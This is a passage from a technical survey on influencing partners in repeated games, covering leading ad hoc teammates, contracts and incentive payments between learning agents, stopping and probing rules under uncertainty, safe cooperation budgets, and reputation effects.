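If the length is uncertain, δ can stand for the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues set this chance to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma, and the models' cooperation in repeated play hardly changed. With that game's payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to either GRIM or tit for tat whenever δ is at least 1/2, so a player that weighed the future correctly could have behaved the same way at all three values. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models ignored the future. A test below 1/2,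 at 0.3 or 0.4, would be more informative.

### Leading a teammate by the cheapest route

A planner that relies on its own conduct to influence a partner may have several ways to reach the same result, some of which give up less payoff than others. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies this problem for two agents that cannot communicate and share a single payoff. Because the payoff is shared, neither agent can gain by exploiting the other, and the only question is which way sacrifices the least. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) extends this work. It describes a hypothetical old robot on Mars that adapts to whatever other robots do, and a new robot that knows more about where to explore but can influence the old one only by example.

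In the main example, the partner always chooses the best reply to the planner's last action. The agents start in the top-left cell of the payoff matrix, where they earn 25 a round, and could earn 40 in the bottom-right cell.

| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Planner plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Planner plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

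If the planner switches straight to a2 while the partner is still playing b0, the team earns 0 that round. The partner then moves to b2, and the team earns 40 from that round on. Stone and colleagues measure the cost of a route as its total shortfall from 40 a round, counting the starting round, so this route costs 15 + 40 = 55. If the planner goes through a1 first, the team earns 10, then 33 while the partner plays b1, and 40 from then on. This route takes one round longer but costs less, 15 + 30 + 7 = 52.

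Stone and colleagues do not discount future payoffs, and they assume that the game lasts long enough to recover the loss. With a discount factor δ, whether leading is worthwhile can depend on the route. The direct route matches or beats staying at 25 a round only if δ is at least 0.625, whereas the gradual route does so from about 0.56.

The best route also depends on the partner's memory. Suppose the partner replies to the mix of the planner's last three actions. The planner then has to repeat each new action before the partner will move, so every stop along the way costs more. The direct route now costs 95 and the gradual one 96, so the planner should go directly. (The paper prints 106 for the gradual route, because it adds the first round's payoff of 25 where it should add the shortfall of 15.)

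Such choices become more common as the number of actions grows. Stone and colleagues generated random payoff tables for a partner that remembers one action. With three actions per agent, 44 of 1,000 tables had at least one starting point from which the gradual route lost less payoff overall. With ten actions, 928 did. The best route can be found quickly for this kind of partner, but the problem is NP-hard when the partner remembers more than one action, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In about thirty seconds, their program could handle sixty actions per agent when the partner remembered one action, but only four when it remembered five.

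An unreliable partner can also change which outcome the planner should aim for. In another example, the planner should lead a reliable partner to the outcome worth 100. If the partner acts at random 40 per cent of the time, the planner should instead aim for an outcome worth 99, because the planner's action there does better when the partner makes a mistake.

With more than one partner, the planner may be unable to reach the best outcome, however much payoff it gives up. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) describes a team of three that could earn 20 a round if both of the planner's partners changed their actions together. But each partner responds to what the others did last, and neither gains by changing alone, so the planner can get the team to at most 8. Agmon and Stone represent the problem as a graph in which each point is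 a combination of actions and the length of each edge is the shortfall in payoff. They find the best point or loop of points that the planner can reach, then the shortest path to it.

### Contracts and promises

Contracts or a trusted third party may also secure more cooperation than an agent's own conduct can. Tewolde and colleagues scored several arrangements on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Models averaged 0.07 in single games with no arrangement and 0.59 in repeated play with the same partner. The average was 0.70 when a trusted third party chose actions for the players that signed up, and 0.80 when players could make contracts with payments between them. When partners changed but their records were visible, it was only 0.23 or 0.32, depending on how much of the record the models saw.

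The ranking depends partly on the weaker models in the group. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 0.99. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly in the original mix of models. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56. A planner that expects to get the smaller share of the gains from such a contract may prefer to build trust.

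In theory, contracts can do better than repetition, which always leaves mutual defection as a possible equilibrium. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on what happens. They prove that if the agents can see the full state and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. (In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after any history, including ones the players do not expect.) However, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agreement about actions may have to cover every joint action in every state, and so uses agreements that only transfer rewards. Someone also has to enforce the agreement. Rival petrol stations, for example, could not rely on a contract to keep prices high,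 because competition law in most countries forbids it.

A promise can cost even less, since the planner may never have to keep it. Two firms might each earn 4 if both adopt a new standard, 0 if they adopt it alone and 2 if they stay with the old one. Each doubts that the other will adopt, so neither does. If a third party promises 3 to any firm that adopts alone, adopting earns 4 or 3 and staying earns 2. Both firms adopt, and the third party pays nothing. In general, promises that cost nothing in the end can bring about only outcomes that are already Nash equilibria, a result that Monderer and Tennenholtz published in 2004 and that *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) discusses. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so somebody has to keep paying for it.

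### Paying a partner that learns

Machine-learning researchers have built agents that work out for themselves what to pay. In *Learning to Incentivize Others*, or LIO, the method that Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function looks at what the other agents have just done and decides how much reward to give each of them. It learns in a cycle:

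1. The agents play an episode, and the giver pays the others according to its current incentive function.
2. Each recipient adjusts its policy to earn more total reward, counting the payments.
3. The agents play again with their adjusted policies.
4. The giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward in the second episode minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The last step is a version of the investment rule. The giver calculates how a small change in the rewards it gives would have changed the recipient's policy, and how that change in policy would have affected the giver's own reward. It multiplies the two effects and compares the product with what it loses by giving the rewards. The method looks only one learning step ahead, and Yang and colleagues list longer-term effects among the problems they leave open.

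In a game called Escape Room, one player has to pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs of LIO agents, which calculate how their rewards will change the recipient's later behaviour, came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action, without this calculation, solved the game only some of the time. An ordinary learner looks for the consequences of an act within the same episode, but a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later ones.

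Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector and −3 for the player it exploits. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner instead paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself. The pair's total was about −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation. Any payment over 1 makes cooperation the learner's better choice, whatever the payer does. A payer that gave just over 1 and defected would therefore keep almost all of the pair's gain over mutual defection, leaving the learner barely better off.

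The payments did not lastingly change the recipients' disposition either. In Escape Room, the agent that pulled the lever was still receiving them at the end of training. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, one agent learned to clean and the other to collect apples and pay the cleaner. Late in training, the payer also began to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten how to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones because its actual partner no longer missed.

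Later work weakened the evidence from Cleanup. *D3C* (2020) reports that a standard learning algorithm with no incentive payments also came close to the maximum total reward in the simplified version that Yang and colleagues used. The same paper argues that LIO is hard to scale because each agent needs access to the others' policies, incentive functions and rewards. Yang and colleagues had tested a version that estimates the other agents' policies from their behaviour, and it solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

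How much a payer must spend in total depends on how the recipients learn. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players have no regret in the long run, meaning that the amount by which their average reward falls short of the best fixed strategy's shrinks to zero. They show that no fixed total budget is guaranteed to move such players to a better equilibrium if the game goes on long enough, because players in a bad equilibrium could ignore the payments and lose a negligible amount per round. But the average payment per round can shrink as the game gets longer. For simple games, the proven rate is the number of rounds to the power −1/4, so a game sixteen times as long needs half the average payment and eight times the total.

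An agent that rewards others for cooperating also has to scale those rewards to the game's payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, changed the size of all the payoffs during training without changing which outcomes the agents preferred. LIO's cooperation deteriorated in most of the games they tried, because the incentives it had learned to give suited the old payoffs. Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents report their rewards to each other and exchange the differences. If one agent exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma above, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so that the exploiter ends up with −3 and its victim with 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, and this remains true if all the payoffs double. Agents no longer have to learn how large the incentives should be, but both must follow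 the protocol and report their rewards truthfully. An agent that misreports can penalize a partner that has done nothing wrong.

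## Investing in a partner who may not respond

### Evidence and influence

In the two-disposition example, the planner could see whether its partner was wary or trusting. Suppose now that it sees only the partner's moves and starts with a belief of 0.5 that the partner is trusting. A trusting partner cooperates with probability 0.9 and a wary one with probability 0.2, so after the partner cooperates, Bayes' rule raises this belief to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.818.

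This figure describes the partner's disposition when it made its move. If the planner cooperated in the same round, a wary partner has a 0.3 chance of becoming trusting before the next one. The planner's probability that the partner will be trusting in the next round is therefore 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.182 = 0.873. The table gives the results for every combination of moves.

| Belief that the partner is trusting | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
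|---|---|---|
| After seeing the partner's move | 0.818 | 0.111 |
| Next round, if the planner cooperated | 0.873 | 0.378 |
| Next round, if the planner defected | 0.409 | 0.056 |

The first row shows the effect of evidence alone, and the other two add the planner's influence. Evidence alone leaves the belief at 0.5 on average. The partner cooperates with an overall probability of 0.55, which raises the belief to 0.818, and otherwise the belief falls to 0.111, so the average is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.111 ≈ 0.5. With influence, the average rises to 0.65 if the planner cooperates and falls to 0.25 if it defects.

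Confusing the two steps leads a planner to misjudge what works. Suppose the planner cooperates, the partner defects and the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.378. The planner should compare 0.378 with 0.056, which is what the belief would have been if the planner had defected too. If it compared 0.378 with 0.5 instead, it would wrongly conclude that cooperating had backfired.

In this example, the planner loses nothing by not seeing the partner's disposition when δ = 0.9, because cooperating is the best act with either kind of partner. Information has value only if it could change the planner's choice. It could in the variant where cooperation wins over a wary partner half the time, because the best plan there is to cooperate with a wary partner and exploit a trusting one. Even then, if the planner starts from a belief of 0.5, seeing the disposition in every round would add at most 0.9 to a total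 of about 25.

### When to give up

Doubt about the latent dynamics is more serious, because some partners may stay wary however well the planner treats them, and any effort to win their trust is wasted. Suppose the planner can see that its partner is wary and believes with probability *q* that the partner is movable, meaning that each cooperative act has a 0.3 chance of making it trusting. If the partner isn't movable, it will stay wary whatever the planner does.

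With δ = 0.9, a trusting partner is worth 27 to the planner, and giving up on a wary one and defecting forever is worth 18. Trying once more, and giving up if that fails, is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × [0.3q × 27 + (1 − 0.3q) × 18] = 16.8 + 2.43q.

This is at least 18 when q is at least 1.2/2.43, or about 0.494. The planner only needs to look one attempt ahead to find the threshold, because every failure lowers q, so if one more attempt is not worth making, a later one will not be either. Giving up is also final, because a wary partner stays wary when the planner defects, whether or not it is movable, and so the planner learns nothing more about it.

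A movable partner fails to respond with probability 0.7 and an immovable partner never responds, so each failure lowers the planner's probability that the partner is movable from q to 0.7q/(1 − 0.3q). A planner that starts with q = 0.8 lowers it to 0.737, 0.662, 0.578 and then 0.490, and gives up after the fourth failure.

This plan is worth 19.4 at the start. Never trying is worth 18, and cooperating forever without a stopping rule is worth 18.3, because losses from the one partner in five that cannot be moved cancel nearly all of the gain from the others. The stopping rule also leads the planner to abandon about a quarter of the partners it could have won over, since a movable partner fails to respond four times in a row with probability 0.7⁴.

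If the partner's disposition is also hidden, the planner cannot be sure that an attempt has failed. When the partner defects after one cooperative act, the planner lowers its estimate of the chance that the partner is movable from 0.8 to 0.747. If the planner could see that the act had failed, it would lower the estimate to 0.737. The drop is smaller when the disposition is hidden because the act may have worked, since even a trusting partner defects one time in ten.

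The rule also depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. That isn't true with a partner that uses fictitious play, which responds to the other agent's whole record. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a coordination game in which such a partner, having seen one action for *n* rounds, switches only after the planner has played the other action for *n* + 1 rounds. After a hundred rounds of the old action, the first hundred attempts are certain to fail and the next is certain to succeed. The planner above would leave after four failures, even though it could learn nothing from them about whether this partner would eventually switch.

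### Probing

In the stopping problem, each cooperative act is both an investment and the planner's only way to test whether its partner can be influenced. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, list four effects that a learning agent should weigh when choosing an act: the immediate reward, what the act teaches about the environment, what it teaches about the other agents' strategies, and how it changes their future behaviour. They object to learning methods that explore until they reach the best equilibrium, however much reward this loses. In one of their games, two agents with a common payoff earn 10 if they coordinate on either of two good outcomes and suffer a penalty if each aims for a different one. With a large penalty and discounted rewards, a safe outcome worth 2 may be the better choice.

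Testing a partner can be worthwhile. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found that exploration significantly improved the results of an agent that models its rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their later version (1998), the agent kept a probability distribution over models and rated each action by its long-run contribution to both reward and knowledge. This method did better than other ways of exploring.

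But a test can also change the partner for the worse. Suppose the partner has cooperated so far, and the planner thinks it either cooperates unconditionally, with probability *u*, or plays GRIM. Cooperating forever is worth 30 with either type, but the planner never learns which type it faces. It can find out by defecting once. If the partner is unconditional, the planner can go on defecting, for a total of 50. If the partner is GRIM, cooperation ends and the planner gets a total of 14. The test is worthwhile only if 50u + 14(1 − u) exceeds 30, so u must be above 0.444.

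If the partner might play tit for tat instead of GRIM, the defection yields the same information, but the planner can limit the damage by cooperating in the next round, before it has seen the partner's reply. Its total is 29.3 with tit for tat and 48.2 with an unconditional cooperator, so it should test whenever u is above 0.037. The threshold with GRIM is twelve times higher because GRIM never forgives a defection. A planner that doesn't know whether its partner forgives therefore has to estimate that probability too.

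Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally acting at random, without any such calculation. An agent that defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds will more likely than not have triggered permanent defection by a GRIM partner by the fourteenth round.

Learning can produce a strategy close to GRIM. In the simulations of *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents that adjusted how they respond to cooperation and defection reliably passed through an unforgiving phase, in which they almost never cooperated after a defection. The population then moved to either a generous form of tit for tat or constant defection, depending on the agents' learning rates. Defecting to test a partner could therefore do great harm at one point in the partner's training and little at another.

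### Planning without paying for information

The calculations above treat the belief as part of the state, which is seldom practical in larger problems. Two common shortcuts avoid it.

One approach is to act on a *point estimate*, which means picking the most likely possibility and planning as if it were certain. In the stopping problem, the planner treats the partner as movable while q is above 0.5 and as immovable afterwards. At δ = 0.9 this happens to be almost right. But the cut-off stays at 0.5 regardless of how patient the planner is or how much trust is worth, because a planner that treats its guess as certain places no value on learning more.

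The other is the *QMDP approximation*, in which the planner assumes, like some of the robots that Sagheb and colleagues describe, that it will know the hidden state at the next step. It keeps its full belief, but first solves the problem for a fully visible state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then chooses the action with the highest average:

max over a of Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

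The planner still invests if the direct effect on the partner is large enough, but no action gets credit for what it reveals.

In the stopping problem with δ = 0.9, a QMDP planner assumes that even if it defects now, it will learn next round whether the partner is movable and can start investing then if it is. A movable partner that is still wary is worth 21.3 to a planner that knows the partner is movable, so the QMDP planner expects to lose little by waiting. It therefore invests only while q is above 0.783. Starting from q = 0.8, it invests once, fails, and then defects to wait for the information. Defecting teaches it nothing about the partner, so it makes the same calculation every round and can keep waiting forever.

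| Discount factor | Correct threshold for q | Failures before giving up, from q = 0.8 | With a point estimate | With QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.784 | 1 | 4 | never tries |
| 0.90 | 0.494 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.234 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The same error can make a planner less willing to defect. When the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or GRIM, a QMDP planner defects only if u is above 0.889, twice the correct threshold, because it expects to learn whether its partner is exploitable without having to defect to find out.

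QMDP does little harm when the planner learns as much whichever action it takes. In the example that opened this section, the partner's moves reveal just as much about its disposition whether the planner cooperates or defects. The approximation fails when only certain actions are informative, as when the planner is unsure whether its partner responds to kindness.

### Partners that no learner can handle

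Exact planning helps only if the planner's list of possible partners includes the real one. Loftin and Oliehoek ask what a learner can guarantee without such a list. They compare the learner's long-run average payoff with what it would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start.

A learner may be unable to secure an unforgiving partner's cooperation, even when both agents want the same thing. In one example, each agent can choose the first or the second of two options, and a match pays 2 and a mismatch 0. The partner also has a safe action that always pays 1. One possible partner plays the first option until the learner plays the second, and then plays safe forever. Another plays the second option until the learner plays the first, and then plays safe forever. The learner doesn't know which partner it faces, and a wrong first move can't be undone. The best it can do is toss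 a coin, which earns 1.5 a round on average against either partner, when the right choice would have earned 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner *open-ended* if a learner that permanently commits to an action will get the same long-run average payoff as if it had played that action from the beginning, whatever has happened so far. Such a partner eventually forgives any mistake, but they prove that in some games no learning algorithm can guarantee the payoff of the best fixed action against every open-ended partner.

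The proof uses a game in which the reward is 1 if both agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner begins by playing at random.

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner can be one that rewards a different action, the one the learner was least likely to settle on, and only after the learner has stopped looking.
- If the learner never stops switching, the partner can predict how long it will stay with each action and start to match it just after that. The learner always leaves a little too early.

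In both cases the learner almost always sees random play and can learn nothing from it. For learners that may do either, the guaranteed shortfall approaches half the maximum payoff as the number of actions grows.

This is an extreme worst case, because the partner has to know the learner's algorithm, and against some algorithms the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest looking for guarantees against partners that adapt only when they have reason to expect a benefit. Guarantees exist when some fixed period is long enough for the learner to try any course of action and judge its long-run payoff fairly accurately. The fictitious-play partner violates that condition, even though it isn't trying to harm the learner, because the period needed grows with the length of the relationship.

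### Capping the loss

A planner that cannot be sure of identifying its partner can still limit its losses to a bad one. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) list limiting losses as one of three aims that often conflict in repeated play. The other two are playing well against the partner's apparent current strategy and influencing its future behaviour. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to limit losses while still influencing the partner.

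Their benchmark is the *minimax value*, v, the most that a planner can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, v is the payoff for mutual defection. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is at most ε below v against any opponent. A perfectly safe planner (ε = 0) cannot cooperate first, because its partner might defect. The method, ARCTIC, therefore treats ε as the amount the planner is willing to lose.

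The planner chooses its best reply to a mixture of two beliefs. With weight 1 − ε, it believes that the partner will do whatever hurts the planner most. With weight ε, it believes that cooperating now will make the partner cooperate more later and that defecting will make the partner cooperate less. Roman and colleagues prove that any best reply to this mixture is ε-safe when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. The beliefs need not be true, since the planner uses them only to choose behaviour that invites cooperation while limiting its own possible losses.

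After each round, the planner adds its expected payoff minus v to its budget, ε, which is capped at 1. This follows Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule for exploiting opponents safely, which is to risk only what one has won. In Roman and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff is 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A round of mutual cooperation therefore adds 0.5 to the budget, enough to cover the losses from being exploited twice.

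Small stakes can grow quickly in this way. Suppose that cooperating returns, one round later, as much as it put at risk. The planner can then safely cooperate with a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities in the previous two rounds. This probability follows the Fibonacci pattern, growing by a factor of about 1.6 a round. If it starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 100 per cent after eleven rounds, and if it starts at 0.1 per cent, after sixteen. Taking a tenth of the initial risk therefore delays full cooperation by only five rounds. In a long relationship with a responsive partner, the planner loses a negligible share of the gains by starting carefully.

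Roman and colleagues trained neural-network agents on these beliefs and had them play a hundred rounds. They also used the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Full cooperation would earn 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt, and v is worth 25 in both.

| Total over 100 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, with its own kind | Prisoner's dilemma, with an adversary | Stag hunt, with its own kind | Stag hunt, with an adversary |
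|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

The protection worked, with very little loss against the adversary. But with no initial capital, two ARCTIC agents barely cooperated in the stag hunt, where two ordinary learners cooperated almost perfectly. If such a pair followed the rule exactly, they would never start cooperating, because both would defect, earn v and have nothing to invest. Allowing some initial risk helps a great deal here.

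The guarantee requires the planner to know v and to have a clear notion of what counts as cooperation. Roman and colleagues expect both to be difficult to obtain in larger environments. The guarantee also allows the partner to take an unfair share, as long as the planner gets at least v − ε.

The two-disposition example also shows why a cap on losses can't replace a stopping rule. A wary partner that nothing can move still cooperates a fifth of the time, so a planner that defects averages 1.8 a round, 0.8 above the guaranteed value of 1. That surplus offsets the shortfall from two rounds of cooperation, which yield 0.6 each. The planner could repeat this cycle forever and remain safe, but it would average 1 a round instead of 1.8. ARCTIC has this gap because it updates its budget but not its view of whether the partner responds.

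### Steering learners whose rule is unknown

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) combines influence with learning about the partner. The planner is a mediator outside the game that pays learning agents to move them to a better outcome. Zhang and colleagues had studied such payments for learners with no long-run regret. This paper instead assumes *Markovian* agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they now face, including the payments. People often give recent experience too much weight, so this assumption may fit them better than a rule that requires careful use of the whole past. But it leaves out an agent that resents last month's payments, unless the resentment already shows in its current policy.

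The mediator knows the game but not the agents' learning rule. It has a finite list of candidate rules, a simulator for each, and a single run of known length with the real agents, which it cannot restart. Before that run, it uses the simulators to find the strategy that maximises the average, over all candidates, of

β × (how good the agents' final policies are) − (total payments),

where β sets how much the result matters compared with the expense. The strategy may depend on the whole history, so it can include paying in a certain way early on to find out which rule the agents follow. If the list is short, the mediator can condition its payments on the agents' current policies and its belief about the rule. The problem is then a POMDP whose hidden state is the rule itself, and solving it gives information its proper value.

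An exact solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that any strategy that does better on cost or final outcome under one candidate rule does worse on at least one of them under that rule or another. If some strategy can bring the agents within ε/k of the best outcome under each of the k candidate rules, then for large enough β the exact solution brings them within slightly more than ε under every rule. The tolerance is divided by k because the mediator maximises an average over the rules, which can be high even when the result for one rule is bad.

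Both guarantees assume that the true rule is on the list, so the impossibility result of Loftin and Oliehoek does not apply to them. Huang and colleagues also show that the required strategy exists if the mediator can identify the rule with high probability in the time available and still has time to steer the agents from wherever they are by then. For one common family of learners, which shift probability towards actions that do better than average, the mediator can steer the agents from any start that gives every action some probability, provided it has enough time and can make large enough payments.

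The method was tested on two learners playing a stag hunt. Their average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator did not know which.

| | Slow learners: target reached | Slow learners: payments | Fast learners: target reached | Fast learners: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Strategy built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
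| Strategy that uses the belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator that guesses wrong either fails or overpays. The belief-based strategy comes close to the right strategy in both cases, but with slow learners it still misses the target about one time in eight.

With a long list of candidate rules, planning over beliefs takes too much computation, so Huang and colleagues split the run into two stages. The mediator first chooses the payments that best reveal the rule, then treats the likeliest candidate as true and steers accordingly. The second stage relies on a point estimate, but only after the mediator has spent payments on gathering information. This method no longer guarantees an optimal trade-off, but it can still be expected to reach the goal if the exploration stage is long enough to identify the rule.

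Their test had ten agents, some of which might be "avaricious", learning more slowly when payments were high so as to collect more of them. Each agent had one of three levels of greed, which makes 59,049 combinations. Greedy agents behave just like the others until the payments pass a threshold, so the mediator can't identify them with small payments. When it chose payments to expose the difference, it identified the agents' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while varying the payments at random took more than 300. After those 30 steps, its results were close to those of a mediator that had known the types from the start.

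## Reputation as a change in the partner's beliefs

The petrol station owner's rival cannot see her disposition either, so he must judge from her posted prices whether she will keep her price high for as long as he does. In a model of how she can influence that judgement, the latent state is his belief about her, and the latent dynamics follow Bayes' rule.

Economists describe such beliefs with *commitment types*, players who always follow one fixed strategy. The partner thinks the planner is probably an ordinary player, who weighs present payoffs against future ones, but might be a commitment type. The planner's *reputation* is the probability, μ, that the partner assigns to the commitment type. An ordinary planner can raise μ by acting as that type would.

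How much an act raises the planner's reputation depends on how surprising the act is to the partner. Suppose the commitment type is certain to take a particular action, and the partner, allowing for both types, expected that action with probability P. When the partner sees it, the planner's reputation rises from μ to μ/P by Bayes' rule. The reputation doubles if the partner gave the action an even chance, and stays the same if the partner was sure of it.

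### A small chance of tit for tat

If two ordinary players know which round is the last, they reason backwards from it and defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that slight doubt about one player is enough to invalidate this reasoning. In their main model, the partner thinks there is a small probability μ that the planner can only play tit for tat. The partner is ordinary, and both players know it. Neither discounts future payoffs.

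The proof is easiest to follow if payoffs are counted as gains over mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, each player gains 2 from mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 4 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

1. If the planner ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, the partner knows that it is ordinary. The backward argument then applies to the rest of the game, and neither player gains anything more.
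2. Suppose that *n* rounds remain and the partner cooperated in the last one. He can cooperate until the planner defects, and defect from then on. This gains 2n if the planner is tit for tat and loses at most 1 if it is ordinary, so he can count on at least 2μn − 1. If he defected in the last round, he must first sit through one round of retaliation, and can count on 2μ(n − 1) − 2.
3. A player that uses tit for tat never finishes more than 5 behind the other, the difference between exploiting and being exploited once. The partner's guarantee still holds if an ordinary planner imitates tit for tat, so by imitating it the planner can count on at least 2μ(n − 1) − 7.
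4. Now suppose the partner has just cooperated and the planner considers defecting. It would gain at most 4 this round and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 this round and then has n − 1 rounds left, which are worth at least 2μ(n − 2) − 7. Cooperating is better whenever n is greater than 2 + 6/μ.

If the partner believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the planner is committed to tit for tat, an ordinary planner plays exactly as tit for tat would until at most 62 rounds remain. At 1 per cent, the bound is 602 rounds. These bounds don't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time. The bounds are also loose. For one set of payoffs, the formula of Kreps and colleagues allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the planner is certain to play tit for tat, although the partner would then defect only in the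 last round.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even when nobody is deceived. Suppose the partner has found out that the planner is ordinary, but the planner isn't sure the partner knows. The planner still imitates tit for tat, hoping the partner believes the imitation, and the partner acts as if he does because he gains from the cooperation too. Cooperation collapses from the start only if the planner's type is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

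But the outcome depends on the kind of doubt. If the partner suspects only that the planner has unusual payoffs within each round, such as a liking for mutual cooperation, and the partner's own payoffs are common knowledge, both players defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, they may cooperate until near the end or defect throughout. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes a more damaging result that Fudenberg and Maskin published in 1986. By choosing which commitment types are possible, a theorist can obtain almost any pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than a single-round equilibrium would. A theorist who allows only a tit-for-tat type has therefore assumed much of the conclusion.

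### Counting surprises

The result in Fudenberg and Levine's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) depends far less on the list of types. Their planner faces a series of partners, each of whom plays one round, cares only about that round and can see everything the planner has done before. The partners may believe in all sorts of commitment types, as long as they give some probability to the one the planner would most like them to believe in.

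*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the result with a *product-choice game*. A firm chooses how much effort to put in while a customer, who cannot yet see the effort, chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

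Low effort earns the firm 1 more whatever the customer does, so in a single round the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the cheap product, and each gets 1. The customer prefers the expensive product if the chance of high effort is at least 1/2. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, it would, and it would earn 2.

Suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is of a type that always makes high effort, and an ordinary firm decides to imitate that type in every round. Customers buy the cheap product only in rounds when they put the probability of high effort below 1/2. When they then see high effort, the firm's reputation more than doubles. After six such surprises it is above 64 per cent, and a seventh would push it above 100, which is impossible. In general, the number of surprises can be at most

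ln(prior) ÷ ln(threshold) = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 6.6,

which means six in whole rounds. In every other round, customers buy the expensive product and the firm earns 2.

The firm does worst if the six bad rounds, in which it earns 0, all come at the start. The good payoff then has a weight of δ⁶ in the firm's discounted average per round, as *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) makes explicit in its version of the proof. This weight is 0.735 at δ = 0.95 and 0.941 at δ = 0.99, so the firm averages at least 1.47 and 1.88, respectively. It cannot do worse in equilibrium because imitation is always an option. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

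| Prior for the type that always makes high effort | Most surprises possible | Lowest average at δ = 0.95 | Lowest average at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

Making the prior ten thousand times smaller only triples the number of bad rounds, because each surprise multiplies the reputation instead of adding to it. Patience matters more than the prior. With a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.95, the bound is useless, since the firm can always get 1 a round by slacking. With the same prior and δ = 0.99, the bound rules out an equilibrium that the folk theorem allows, in which the firm slacks forever.

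The bad rounds are an investment in the sense used earlier, because the firm gives up 1 in each of them and gains 1 in each later round, compared with slacking throughout. It also knows in advance the most it can lose, unlike a planner trying to win over a partner that may never change its behavior.

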